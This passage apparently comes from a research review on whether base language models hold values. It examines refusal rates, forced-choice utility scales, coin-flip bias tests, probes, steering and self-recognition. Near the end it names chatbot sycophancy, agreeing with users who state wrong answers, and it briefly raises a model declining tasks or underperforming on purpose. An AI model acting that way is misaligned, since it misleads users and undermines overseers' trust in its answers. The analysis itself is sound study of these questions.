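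A commenter on the post changed the implied speaker in the same kind of test, using Pythia-12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing the assistant as giving helpful, detailed and polite answers, the model refused all of them, although many of the refusals were confused. This was one person's informal check, but it is the clearest example here of a base model's apparent scruples depending on a sentence about who is speaking.

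Another commenter guessed that a base model would expect a henchman to be much less scrupulous than an assistant. A researcher could easily test this by changing only the label, from "assistant" to "henchman", "nurse" or "chemistry teacher", and comparing the refusal rates with those of similar characters in the training text. If refusals rose and fell with the character, that would support the mixture reading. If the model's henchmen were consistently more reluctant than real writers' henchmen, there would be some reason to think the network itself leans against harm. Nguyen's base models showed little or no lean towards harmless tasks when they wrote the user's words, which is some evidence that the refusals belong to the assistant's role.

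### Chatbot text in newer training data

The character that base models produce for the label "assistant" has probably changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. People have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, and developers have added text written by their own models to pretraining data. A base model trained on this text should predict that an assistant will sound like a chatbot.

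In an invented example, an older collection of training text contains 1,000 dialogues in which one labeled speaker asks another for something harmful, and the other refuses in 300. A model that copies these frequencies refuses 30% of the time. A newer collection adds 4,000 chatbot transcripts of such requests, with refusals in 3,600. The refusal rate rises to 3,900 out of 5,000, or 78%. The model's replies in forum-style text may hardly change, because forum threads are laid out differently from the transcripts and are far more numerous in the collection.

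Filtering can have a similar effect without any chatbot text. If the developer removes 400 of the 700 older dialogues in which the second speaker helps, the refusal rate rises to 300 out of 600, or 50%. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that both filtering and chatbot text may have affected the models in the study. The developers of Gemma 2 filtered its pretraining data to remove unwanted or unsafe text. The pretraining data for Qwen 1.5, another model in the study, is less well documented, but the data for its successor, Qwen2, included text written by earlier Qwen models and high-quality instruction data.

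LLaMA 1 is the most useful case because its web text dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model doesn't need chatbot transcripts to refuse. LLaMA 1 usually refused in a few blunt words, while many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma were surprisingly similar to a post-trained chatbot's. Because of LLaMA 1, the commenter who first suggested filtering as the cause decided that it wasn't the full explanation, but still thought it might explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

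This is reasonable evidence that newer training text changes how a base model's assistant talks, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from chatbot transcripts. The three models differ in size and training method as well as data, and Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 seemed less capable overall. Another commenter couldn't find any similar refusals in the Pile, so the older models' refusals have no simple explanation either. The models may be generalizing some of them from other kinds of dialogue in which people refuse.

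How often a base model produces chatbot transcripts by default should depend on how empty the prompt is. Given only a start-of-document marker, the model should produce them about as often as they appear in the training text, because its first token follows the frequencies with which documents begin. Most of its other output would be ordinary web pages and code, which rarely state a moral view, and small models often just repeat themselves. A question followed by a space for an answer should produce chatbot transcripts more often, because they make up a much larger share of documents with that layout. Given "Tell me about yourself", davinci-002 produced thousands of human life stories. A newer base model could well answer as an AI assistant some of the time, and a researcher could mistake that prediction about chatbots for the network's own account of itself.

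## Forced choices and tests of coherent preference

In a forced choice, a researcher asks a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allows no other answer. A single choice reveals little, but a researcher can check whether hundreds of them are consistent. Someone who prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to $10 should also prefer the horse to the $10. Interpretationists care about this consistency because a set of desires full of contradictions can't be used to predict behavior. The best-known study of this kind found that chatbots' choices were surprisingly consistent, but it included no base models. A base model later came last out of 16 model configurations on a stricter test, though that result seems to reflect the scoring at least as much as the model's values.

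### Turning choices into a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two of these at a time, labeled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually sampled ten answers to each prompt, then swapped the two outcomes and asked again, so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out.

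They then looked for a single scale of utilities (numbers for how much the model values each outcome) that would explain all the choices. Real choices are a little inconsistent, so they used a Thurstonian model, which lets each outcome's utility vary from one choice to the next along a bell curve. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

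Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

Suppose the fall in poverty, the kayak and the $10 have average utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the fall in poverty over the kayak, a 69% chance of choosing the kayak over the $10, and a 96% chance of choosing the fall in poverty over the $10, even if the model was never asked about that last pair. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the averages and variances to some of a model's choices, then counted how often the fitted scale predicted its usual choice on other pairs. If the model usually chose the $10 over the fall in poverty while keeping its other two preferences, its choices would be circular, and no set of averages could reproduce all three.

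### Coherence in chatbots

"Utility Engineering" tested 23 language models and ranked them by score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The more capable models made more decisive choices, and a utility scale predicted those choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%.

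In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or put the question after a long software log. They concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense" and that the models weren't just parroting opinions.

The 33 models listed for most of the paper's experiments are all chat or instruction-following versions. Any of them could be answering as the Assistant every time, and one well-defined character would give stable answers in any language. So the study is direct evidence only about post-trained models.

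More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping pretraining data. If so, large base models should already share most of these utilities. But companies also post-train their chatbots towards similar ideals, and newer training text includes the output of older chatbots. Testing base models and their post-trained versions on the same 500 outcomes would help to separate these explanations.

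The forced-choice method would need changes before it could be used on a base model. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. With $10,000 it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car. They interpret always choosing the first option as a chatbot's way of expressing indifference, and the evidence for GPT-4o is good, since its answers changed sensibly with the amount of money.

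The same pattern in a base model usually means the format has failed, as it did when Liu and colleagues' base models nearly always chose option 1. Averaged over both orders, such answers would give every outcome about the same utility, just as real indifference would. To tell the two apart, a researcher can make one option better, as happened with the car, until the choice ought to change.

### Several orderings under one scale

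A good fit doesn't show that the choices came from one chooser. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who developed this kind of model in the 1920s, used it to rank crimes by seriousness from the pooled judgments of a group of students. The scale described the group rather than any one student. In the same way, a base model could answer each question as a different person, and its answers could still fit a single scale well as long as most of those people broadly agreed.

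Mazeika and colleagues told one post-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to answer as various American politicians, and fitted a separate scale to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A single network can therefore produce several different scales, and here the preferences clearly belong to the characters. The researchers built these profiles to map the political leanings of chatbots, but the result shows why a scale fitted to a base model's answers might blend the preferences of several characters.

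Pooling authors' preferences can also produce a cycle when each author's preferences are consistent. Suppose a base model writes as three kinds of author equally often. The first ranks honesty first, then kindness, then loyalty. The second ranks kindness, then loyalty, then honesty, and the third ranks loyalty, then honesty, then kindness. Over many separate prompts, the model will choose honesty over kindness, kindness over loyalty, and loyalty over honesty, each two thirds of the time.

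A researcher could test this by asking for all three choices in the same document, many times over. On the mixture reading, one author makes all three choices, so no document contains a cycle. On the average reading, each choice is an independent draw with a two-thirds chance of matching the pooled majority, so a third of the documents will contain a cycle (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other). If cycles appear in the pooled choices but not within documents, that would be strong evidence that the average combines several orderings. Real authors aren't perfectly consistent, so in practice the comparison would be between a low rate of cycles and a higher one.

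### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that it's easy to fit a utility scale to a fixed list of choices. They argue that a better test of whether someone has values is whether those values extend to new cases. If you prefer A to B, and someone improves A in the respect that made it attractive, you should still prefer it to B. If you prefer B instead, your preferences form a cycle, in which you prefer A to B, B to the improved A, and the improved A to A.

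The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made each into a ladder of seven steps, with the original in the middle. One starts from "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its lowest step is ten minutes of faint contentment, and its highest is ten minutes of happiness so intense that the person laughs or cries. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, people checked and revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 then compared and ranked them. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed three tests, one of which required GPT-5.5 to put all seven steps in the right order.

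They then had each model choose between every step and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. Each pairing of a ladder and an outcome gives a curve of seven numbers, the share of the time the model chose each step. The curve shouldn't fall as the steps improve. The researchers measured each model's 3,000 curves in four ways.

The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never go down, even slightly, from one step to the next. Flat stretches are allowed.

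Isotonic fit is a less strict measure. It finds the closest curve that never reverses direction and measures how much of the variation that curve explains, with 1 as a perfect fit. The researchers give the example of a curve that runs 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90, which fails the strict test because of the dip from 0.50 to 0.48 but has an isotonic fit of 0.9996. Seven random numbers would score about 0.27 on average if the direction of the fit were fixed in advance.

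The trend test, named after Jonckheere and Terpstra, asks whether the choices rise with the steps by more than chance would explain.

For held-out prediction, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the results for each ladder and used it to predict the other 20%. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to a random case in which the model chose the step than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Prediction is also helped by some comparison outcomes being easy to beat at any step, so the researchers repeated the test with the steps shuffled to see how much the steps contributed.

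The only base model in the study was GLM-4.5 Base, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The study also included the post-trained version of GLM-4.5, which can either reason at length before answering or reply immediately.

| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5 post-trained, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that never go down | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Average isotonic fit | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
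| Held-out prediction (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| The same with the steps shuffled | 0.592 | 0.698 |
| Ladders whose steps improved prediction | 99% | 98% |

The base model scored far lower on the strict test than any other configuration. The next lowest score was 25.3%, for the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning off. But the base model had the second-highest isotonic fit and the second-highest share of upward trends of all 16 configurations, and the steps improved prediction on more of its ladders than on any other model's.

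The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these curves. An appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but "wrongly-directed". This is hard to reconcile with the 87.4%, because the trend test that Ajayi and colleagues describe counts only upward trends. The isotonic fit doesn't show the direction, because they used the better of a rising and a falling fit. If the trend test worked as described, most of the base model's curves rose, and the model failed the strict test because of dips along the way.

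### How the scoring affects strict order

The researchers scored the base model differently from all the others. The post-trained models answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. At that temperature a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the share for each step will usually be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. For the base model, they used the log-probabilities of the answers, which can produce any value between 0 and 1.

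This matters a lot for a test that one small dip can fail. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing each of the seven steps over the alligator are 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.70, whichever order the options come in. These probabilities fail the test because the fourth is 0.01 lower than the third. But at temperature 0 the same model would choose the step 20 times out of 20 at all seven steps, giving a flat line at 1, which passes.

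A model that ignored the question and always answered "A" would also get 100% on this measure. It would choose the step in ten of the 20 trials every time, so its curve would be flat at 0.5.

Flat curves account for some of the high scores. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on scored 80.1% on the strict test, the best result in the study. Only 58.0% of its curves had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed the strict test without one. Ajayi and colleagues mention that its curves were notably flat. A flat curve could be reasonable, since someone may prefer saving an alligator to any amount of happiness that lasts ten minutes, but passing the test with one is weak evidence of coherence.

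The base model passes 10.1% of the time. If the six moves up a ladder were independent, that would mean each move went the right way about 68% of the time, compared with 96% for the post-trained GLM-4.5. The gap is real, but a rate near 68% could come from a network that puts the steps roughly in order and whose probabilities vary with the wording.

Weak preferences also lower a model's score on held-out prediction, even when they are orderly. If a model chooses the better half of the steps 60% of the time and the worse half 40% of the time, exactly as its preferences imply, even someone who knew those preferences perfectly couldn't predict its individual choices with an AUC above 0.6. So the base model's lower AUC may partly reflect weaker preferences rather than less orderly ones.

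The trend test and the prediction test both need counts of choices, but Ajayi and colleagues don't explain how they got counts from the base model's log-probabilities. If they drew 20 simulated answers for each pair, chance alone would have added dips to many curves.

The researchers could easily check how much the scoring matters by recording only which letter the base model gives the higher probability in each order, or by reading log-probabilities from the post-trained GLM-4.5. If the gap between 10.1% and 79.5% shrank to a few points, it would have been an artifact of the scoring. Some of the gap would probably remain, because GPT-5.4 Nano and the other post-trained models all gave answers in the same way and still ranged from 25.3% to 80.1%.

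### Whether the ladders support the mixture reading

Ajayi and Chowdhury work at the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, whose slides for *Incoherent Values?* describe the GLM-4.5 result as "strong support" for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas, from which post-training selects. This is a natural interpretation, since many personas ought to be less consistent than one.

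Under the mixture formula, however, a base model's probability of choosing a step is a weighted average of its authors' probabilities. If every author is at least as likely to choose a better step as a worse one, that average can't fall as the steps improve. Nearly everyone prefers ten minutes of great happiness to ten minutes of mild contentment, so a mixture of sensible people should pass the strict test on that ladder. A model that writes with the average opinion of its training text should pass too, as should one with a steady lean of its own, so none of the three readings predicts the dips.

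A mixture of writers could produce a dip in the curve if they disagreed about which end of the ladder is better. Of the 100 ladders, 29 concern American politics and policies, where writers may well disagree in this way. In an invented example, a policy becomes more ambitious at each step. Its supporters choose it 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70%, 90% and 90% of the time, and its opponents choose it 90%, 70%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the model's curve is 50%, 40%, 30%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 50%, which falls and then recovers.

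But curves like that have a poor isotonic fit, about 0.43 in this example, while the base model's curves averaged 0.964. Even if all its other curves fitted perfectly, at most about 6% could look like this one. About 90% failed the strict test, so open disagreement between authors can't explain most of the failures.

The weights on the authors might also shift a little from step to step, because each step is worded differently and a more effusive description could suggest a different kind of document with a different kind of respondent. Such shifts could produce small dips and would be compatible with the mixture reading. A network with no authors in it could also produce small dips if it is sensitive to wording. The middle step is often a short sentence from the original list ("A human is happy for ten minutes"), while its neighbors are long sentences written by Claude. In the slides' example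 of incoherence, the post-trained GLM-4.5 weighs human happiness against the alligator, and one of its two dips comes at the move to the middle step. If the base model's dips also cluster there, the likely cause is the style of the sentences.

The ladders also have flaws. GPT-5.5 checked the original 146 for confounding changes between neighboring steps and found none in only nine. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept those that passed the other two tests. They acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighboring steps apart, which would make some reversals meaningless.

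In the paper, Ajayi and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than in the slides. They say current models have "inherited distributional regularity" rather than coherent values, and suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text. As evidence, they point out that the models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree (averaging 40% and 38% with reasoning off), and most consistent on life and species (68%). However, the final set had only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, which is too few to show that disagreement was the cause.

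They also dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale. Among the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off, the middle size did best on the strict test (54.1%), ahead of the largest (41.3%) and the smallest (25.3%). These models are also post-trained, and the researchers note that a company may well have trained its smaller models to imitate the larger ones. The only base-model score comes from one size of one model.

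The study's most useful finding about base models is that GLM-4.5 Base responds to the content of forced choices, whereas many of the smaller base models in earlier questionnaires responded mainly to the option letters. GLM-4.5 Base's probabilities rose with the quality of the outcome on most curves, and knowing the step helped predict its choices on 99 of the 100 ladders.

### Coin flips

Coin flips avoid some of these problems because a model without a lean should predict each side 50% of the time. In the original experiment by Marks and colleagues, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards its preferred tasks, while its base model stayed near 50%. The experiment covered only one company's model and 50 prompts.

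Nguyen repeated the experiment in September 2026 with three families of openly available models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks, such as planning a student's revision for a statistics exam, with each of ten harmful ones, such as using a stolen credit card without arousing suspicion. Each of the 100 pairs appeared four times, so that each task came first in half of the prompts and heads led to the harmful task in half of them. This kept a bias toward the word "heads" from looking like a preference for either kind of task.

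Nguyen's measure is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one. A fair predictor scores 0, and a model that made the harmless outcome twice as likely as the harmful one would score 0.33. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, so it gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%. The base models scored close to 0 at every size except the largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, which leaned mildly towards the harmless outcome.

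These results are more reliable than those based on answer letters in a questionnaire, because the models were clearly predicting a coin flip. The words for heads and tails together typically received 91% of the probability, and never less than 56%.

There is decent evidence that the lean comes from teaching the Assistant how to behave, though it depends on two versions of one model, the fully open OLMo. Its developers released the versions between the base model and the finished chatbot, and Nguyen ran the test on each. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version, the score barely changed while the model trained on example dialogues, then jumped when it trained on pairs of chat replies, one better than the other. A sister model also trained on ranked pairs, but its pairs compared good and bad reasoning instead of good and bad conduct, and its score stayed near the base model's throughout.

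The base model may be less neutral than its output suggests. Nguyen also read OLMo's predictions partway through the network using the logit lens, which applies the network's last step early to see what it would predict if it stopped there. About nine tenths of the way through, the base model's score rose to 0.31, a probability of roughly 66% for the harmless outcome. By the output it was back to 0.10, or 55%. Nguyen takes this to mean that the base model already represents some preference for harmless tasks, which its final layers mostly cancel.

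That could be a trace of a bias that pretraining suppresses. But intermediate readings aren't predictions, and the training penalty applies only at the output. Working out which result the user hopes for would also help a network continue this prompt, since the user's next words depend on it. The network would then ignore that hope when predicting how the coin lands, but a reading taken before that point would reflect it.

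The test is also narrow, because all 20 tasks are either plainly innocent or plainly terrible. A score near 0 shows that base models don't skew a random choice to avoid helping with a crime, but they might still favor one side on questions where decent people disagree, such as whether to lie to a dying person.

A coin flip in a story would leave a model more room to favor one outcome, since authors don't choose the result at random when a character's fate depends on it. A researcher could cut off a few hundred published stories while the coin is in the air, have a base model finish them, and compare how often the decent character wins in the model's endings and in the originals.

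### Knowing what people prefer

The results of the ladder and coin experiments seem to conflict. GLM-4.5 Base assigned higher probabilities to better states of the world, while the base models in the coin experiments mostly didn't make the better outcome more likely. The experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't direct, but this pattern is what we would expect from a predictor that has learned what people prefer and has no preferences of its own.

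When asked which state of the world it would prefer, a base model predicts how someone would answer. Nearly everyone prefers more happiness to less, so a good predictor will rank happier states higher. The model needs this knowledge to write villains as well as saints, because a villain's threat only makes sense if the victim would hate the outcome. High scores on this kind of test are therefore evidence of moral knowledge, but they would be the same whether or not the model favored what it knew to be good.

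Ajayi and colleagues came close to measuring this knowledge separately. They also had the models compare steps within a ladder, and the post-trained models agreed with the intended order 90.8% to 99.4% of the time. They couldn't report a figure for the base model because they ran out of access to the right chips. A score in the high nineties would have shown that the base model knew which outcomes were better and had trouble only when comparing them with something unrelated, like the alligator.

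Unsupervised elicitation gets moral judgments out of a pretrained model without human labels. A researcher collects many short descriptions of conduct, and a search program tries out verdicts ("acceptable" or "wrong") until it finds a set in which the model can predict each verdict from all the others. If these verdicts match what most people think, the match shows that a moral code runs through the training text and that the model has learned it well enough to complete it from examples.

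The search looks for the most predictable set of verdicts, which is likely to be the one that most writers share, so finding a code this way doesn't show that the network holds it. A strict religious sect's verdicts are also consistent with one another, and a network trained on enough of its sermons could complete those too if the first few examples fit the sect's code. The method finds the dominant code among those the network has learned, which is roughly what both the average and the mixture readings predict.

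To separate what the network knows from what it prefers, the researcher needs a task where its knowledge doesn't help predict the text but its preferences could still show. The coin flip is such a task, because what someone wants doesn't affect how a coin lands.

### From choices to actions

A preference should also affect behavior when nobody is asking about it. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which one painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. They compared each answer with the option that ranked highest in the model's forced choices. The two matched more than 60% of the time for the largest models.

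That is a reasonable sign that their choices and free answers have something in common. The evidence may be weaker than it seems, since the model is still giving an opinion in a chat, only without the lettered options. The relationship was much weaker in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named its top-ranked outcome in its free answers 36.6% of the time. When the researchers trained it to choose as a simulated assembly of citizens would, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but its free answers then matched its new top choices only 30.0% of the time.

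Nguyen found a link that is harder to explain as models merely stating opinions. Nguyen asked post-trained models which of two tasks they would rather do, and the strength of the preference predicted how far the same pair would bias the coin flip in the user's message. The correlation was positive in all six models tested, and 0.46 when Nguyen combined them. A preference that the Assistant states in its own turn therefore also affects text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. This doesn't show that the Assistant would decline a task or do it badly on purpose.

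All of this evidence comes from post-trained models. Base models are harder to test than chatbots because they have no persistent character whose stated preferences and later actions can be compared.

A version of the test for base models would have to look for agreement between kinds of text. A researcher could have the model write an interview in which the interviewee must choose between paintings, and, in separate documents, continue a story in which a curator has time to save one painting from a burning gallery. On the mixture reading, the curators can differ, but they should favor famous paintings about as often as curators in human stories do. If the model's curators and interviewees both kept choosing the same less famous picture, far more often than human writers have their characters choose it, that would be the first sign of a preference that doesn't depend on which speaker the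 model is writing.

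## Evidence from inside the network

Questionnaires, life stories and forced choices measure a base model through the text it writes, and that text always has an implied author. Researchers can also examine the network's internal state while it processes a document, or change that state and see how the text changes. This avoids some problems with option letters and answer formats. But as with forced choices, a base model's knowledge of what people value can look like a value of its own.

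### Activations, probes and steering

A network processes each token in a series of layers. At each point in the series, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer adjusts these numbers by adding to them, and the network computes the probabilities for the next token from the final list.

A linear probe is a formula that estimates some property of a text from the network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many texts with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and records the activations for each. A statistical fit then finds a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted numbers add up to a high score for positive reviews and a low score for negative ones. Suppose a network had only three numbers per token, and the fit gave weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. A new review with activations of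 2, −1 and 0.5 would score 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If positive reviews usually score above zero, the probe would classify this one as positive.

The probe's weights also define a direction, a pattern of raising some activations and lowering others. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model writes, then compares the text with what the model normally produces. Researchers can also find a direction without a probe, by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another.

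A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Steering can show that changing the activations along a certain direction affects the text, but this doesn't show that the network relied on that direction beforehand, because the researcher may have pushed it into a state it would never reach by itself.

### Helpful people in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. They had post-trained models play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the activations for each role and for the answers the model gave as the Assistant, then subtracted the mean of the role averages from the Assistant average. They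 call the result the Assistant Axis.

Steering a post-trained model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity. The three models in the experiment took on different identities, although on the shoggoth view steering might have revealed the character behind the mask. Qwen 3 32B often invented a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma 2 27B favored nonhuman characters, and Llama 3.3 70B took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma both began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. This is some evidence of a shared tendency, but a theatrical voice isn't surprising, because the far end of the steering axis is an average over hundreds of roles, including oracles and ghosts.

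Lu and colleagues then took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They gave the base models five sentence openings to complete. Three concerned the speaker's purpose, such as "My job is to", and two concerned the speaker's character, such as "I would describe myself as". The models generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted these into categories.

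Steering towards the Assistant made both base models more likely to describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant. Spiritual and religious purposes became significantly rarer in both. The speakers more often described their character with words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing, anxious and stubborn, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

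Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters that already exist in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. This fits the mixture reading well. Someone who writes "My job is to" could be a pastor, a web developer or a counselor, and the added direction seems to give more weight to the counselor. For this to happen, the network only has to distinguish counselors from pastors, so the experiment can't show whether either base model leans towards helpful people when nobody steers it.

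The researchers also ran base Gemma on the role-playing answers that post-trained Gemma had written. They found the main directions along which the roles differed in each version and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The top three had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. In both versions, the most important direction had characters such as the engineer at one end and the bard at the other. This is good evidence that the distinctions between characters come from pretraining. Because both versions were given the same text, it is not good evidence that the base model would play the characters in the same way.

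Lu and colleagues report an even higher similarity, above 0.99, between the two versions' average activations for each role. That figure is less informative than it looks, because all of a network's activations may share a large component. For example, the lists (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, even though their second numbers have opposite signs.

### Predicting which tasks a chatbot prefers

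If a base model has preferences, a probe might find them. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a researcher first measured the preferences of the post-trained Gemma 3 27B by having it choose which of two tasks to complete. The researcher used 10,000 tasks, with about 15 comparisons per task, and fitted a utility scale like the one Mazeika and colleagues used. The model strongly preferred maths and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests. Three repetitions of the whole measurement gave nearly the same scale.

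The researcher then trained probes to predict a task's utility from the network's activations as it read the task by itself. To check whether a probe had learned more than the subject of each task, the researcher divided the tasks into 12 topics, trained on 11 of them, and tested on the one left out. For comparison, the researcher did the same with the output of a sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. All the probes, including the one that used base Gemma's activations, were trained to predict the preferences of post-trained Gemma.

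| Source of the numbers | Correlation with post-trained Gemma's preferences on new topics | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |
| Base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| Sentence-embedding model | 0.35 | 12% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. For post-trained Gemma, the correlation was 0.86 on familiar topics and only slightly lower on new ones. For base Gemma, it fell much more. The two versions differed most on harmful requests, legal and security questions, sensitive fiction, maths and coding, all areas that post-training emphasizes.

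A probe can predict a model's preferences well without detecting anything like a preference. Suppose half of the tasks are maths problems with an average utility of 1, the other half are on other subjects with an average of −1, and utilities within each half have a standard deviation of 1. A probe that detected only whether a task was about maths would have a correlation of 0.71 with the model's preferences, even though it could not predict which maths problems the model preferred.

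Testing on new topics rules out a probe this simple, but some features are shared by tasks on every topic. A task can be clear or vague, harmful or harmless, and may or may not have one right answer. A base model needs to represent these features because they affect what text comes next. For example, a request for something dangerous may be followed by a refusal or an argument. If post-trained Gemma prefers clear tasks with one right answer, a probe on base Gemma could learn to detect such tasks and work on new topics without detecting any preference for them. The sentence-embedding model is a weak control for this because it's much smaller than Gemma and may represent fewer of these features.

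*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations for base Gemma's result. One is that the base model represents what its current character values, using the same machinery for every character. The other is that it has learned complex descriptions that correlate with being valued. Similarly, an animal could represent "this action leads to food" without that representation being a desire for food. Post-training might later turn such a description into something that drives choices.

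Neither explanation requires the base model to have preferences of its own. The utilities belong to the post-trained model, so a correlation of 0.63 is evidence that pretraining supplies much of the information those preferences depend on. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses probes on pretrained models to draw on similar information, extending preference labels to more examples for further training. For this to work, the network must distinguish examples that fit the labels from those that don't, but it need not prefer either.

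### Whether a base model recognizes its own text

An agent that used its text to achieve a goal would benefit from recognizing which text it had written. Kulveit's worry that the predictive ground layer might notice its own presence in the text it processes also depends on this ability. Pretraining does not reward this ability, because the network never processes its own output during pretraining.

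G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested for it by using entropy to measure how uncertain a model is about the next token. Unlike Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, they did not scale entropy to a maximum of 1. When the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B wrote as the Assistant, its median entropy was 0.02, so it was typically almost certain of the next token. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, about the same uncertainty as choosing among six equally likely tokens.

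Some of that gap could come from chatbots writing predictable text. To check, the researchers had the post-trained Llama read answers that it and four other chatbots had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, especially when they appeared in the Assistant's turn. Each of the other four models was also most certain on its own answers. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on the post-trained Llama's answers as on the other models' answers.

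This result doesn't quite show that base Llama fails to recognize its own writing, because the answers came from its post-trained version. Better evidence comes from G. and Lindsey, who, like Nguyen, tested versions of a model from each stage of its training, in this case OLMo 3 32B. They had each version read its own text and other models' text, and the base version's entropy was no lower on its own text than on the others'.

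The difference appeared after OLMo trained on example dialogues, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. It spread to other text after training on ranked pairs of responses, and grew again after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. In a separate comparison of post-trained models, the difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in models with about 70 billion. A base model much larger than OLMo could therefore behave differently. A model could also recognize its own text without becoming more certain about the next token.

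A tendency in base models may have helped this ability develop. When base Llama reads a token it had given a high probability, its next prediction is usually more certain. Its entropy fell as its text went on at low temperatures, but stayed about the same at a temperature of 1. This doesn't require the model to recognize its own text, since a predictable document by someone else should have the same effect.

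G. and Lindsey also tested whether models choose a topic before they start to write. They gave base and post-trained Llama eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 completions of each. The post-trained model concentrated on fewer topics in all eight cases. The researchers also started the models' answers for them with a topic such as haggis. The post-trained model was less certain when this start followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe haggis, which suggests that it had already settled on another food. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the start narrowed down a choice it had not yet made.

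The base model's behavior resembles the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe, in which the model has no object in mind. If a base model has values, they probably aren't plans that it makes before writing. It could still have a consistent tendency, which doesn't depend on recognizing its own text.

### Agreeing with what the text states

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong. This sycophancy is usually blamed on post-training, which rewards responses people like. But in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a base model already has much of the mechanism.

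The researchers first studied the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly. When a user stated a wrong answer in the prompt ("I believe the answer is (B)"), the model switched to a wrong answer on about a third of the questions. The researchers then looked for the attention heads that caused the switch. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and this model has 1,024 of them.

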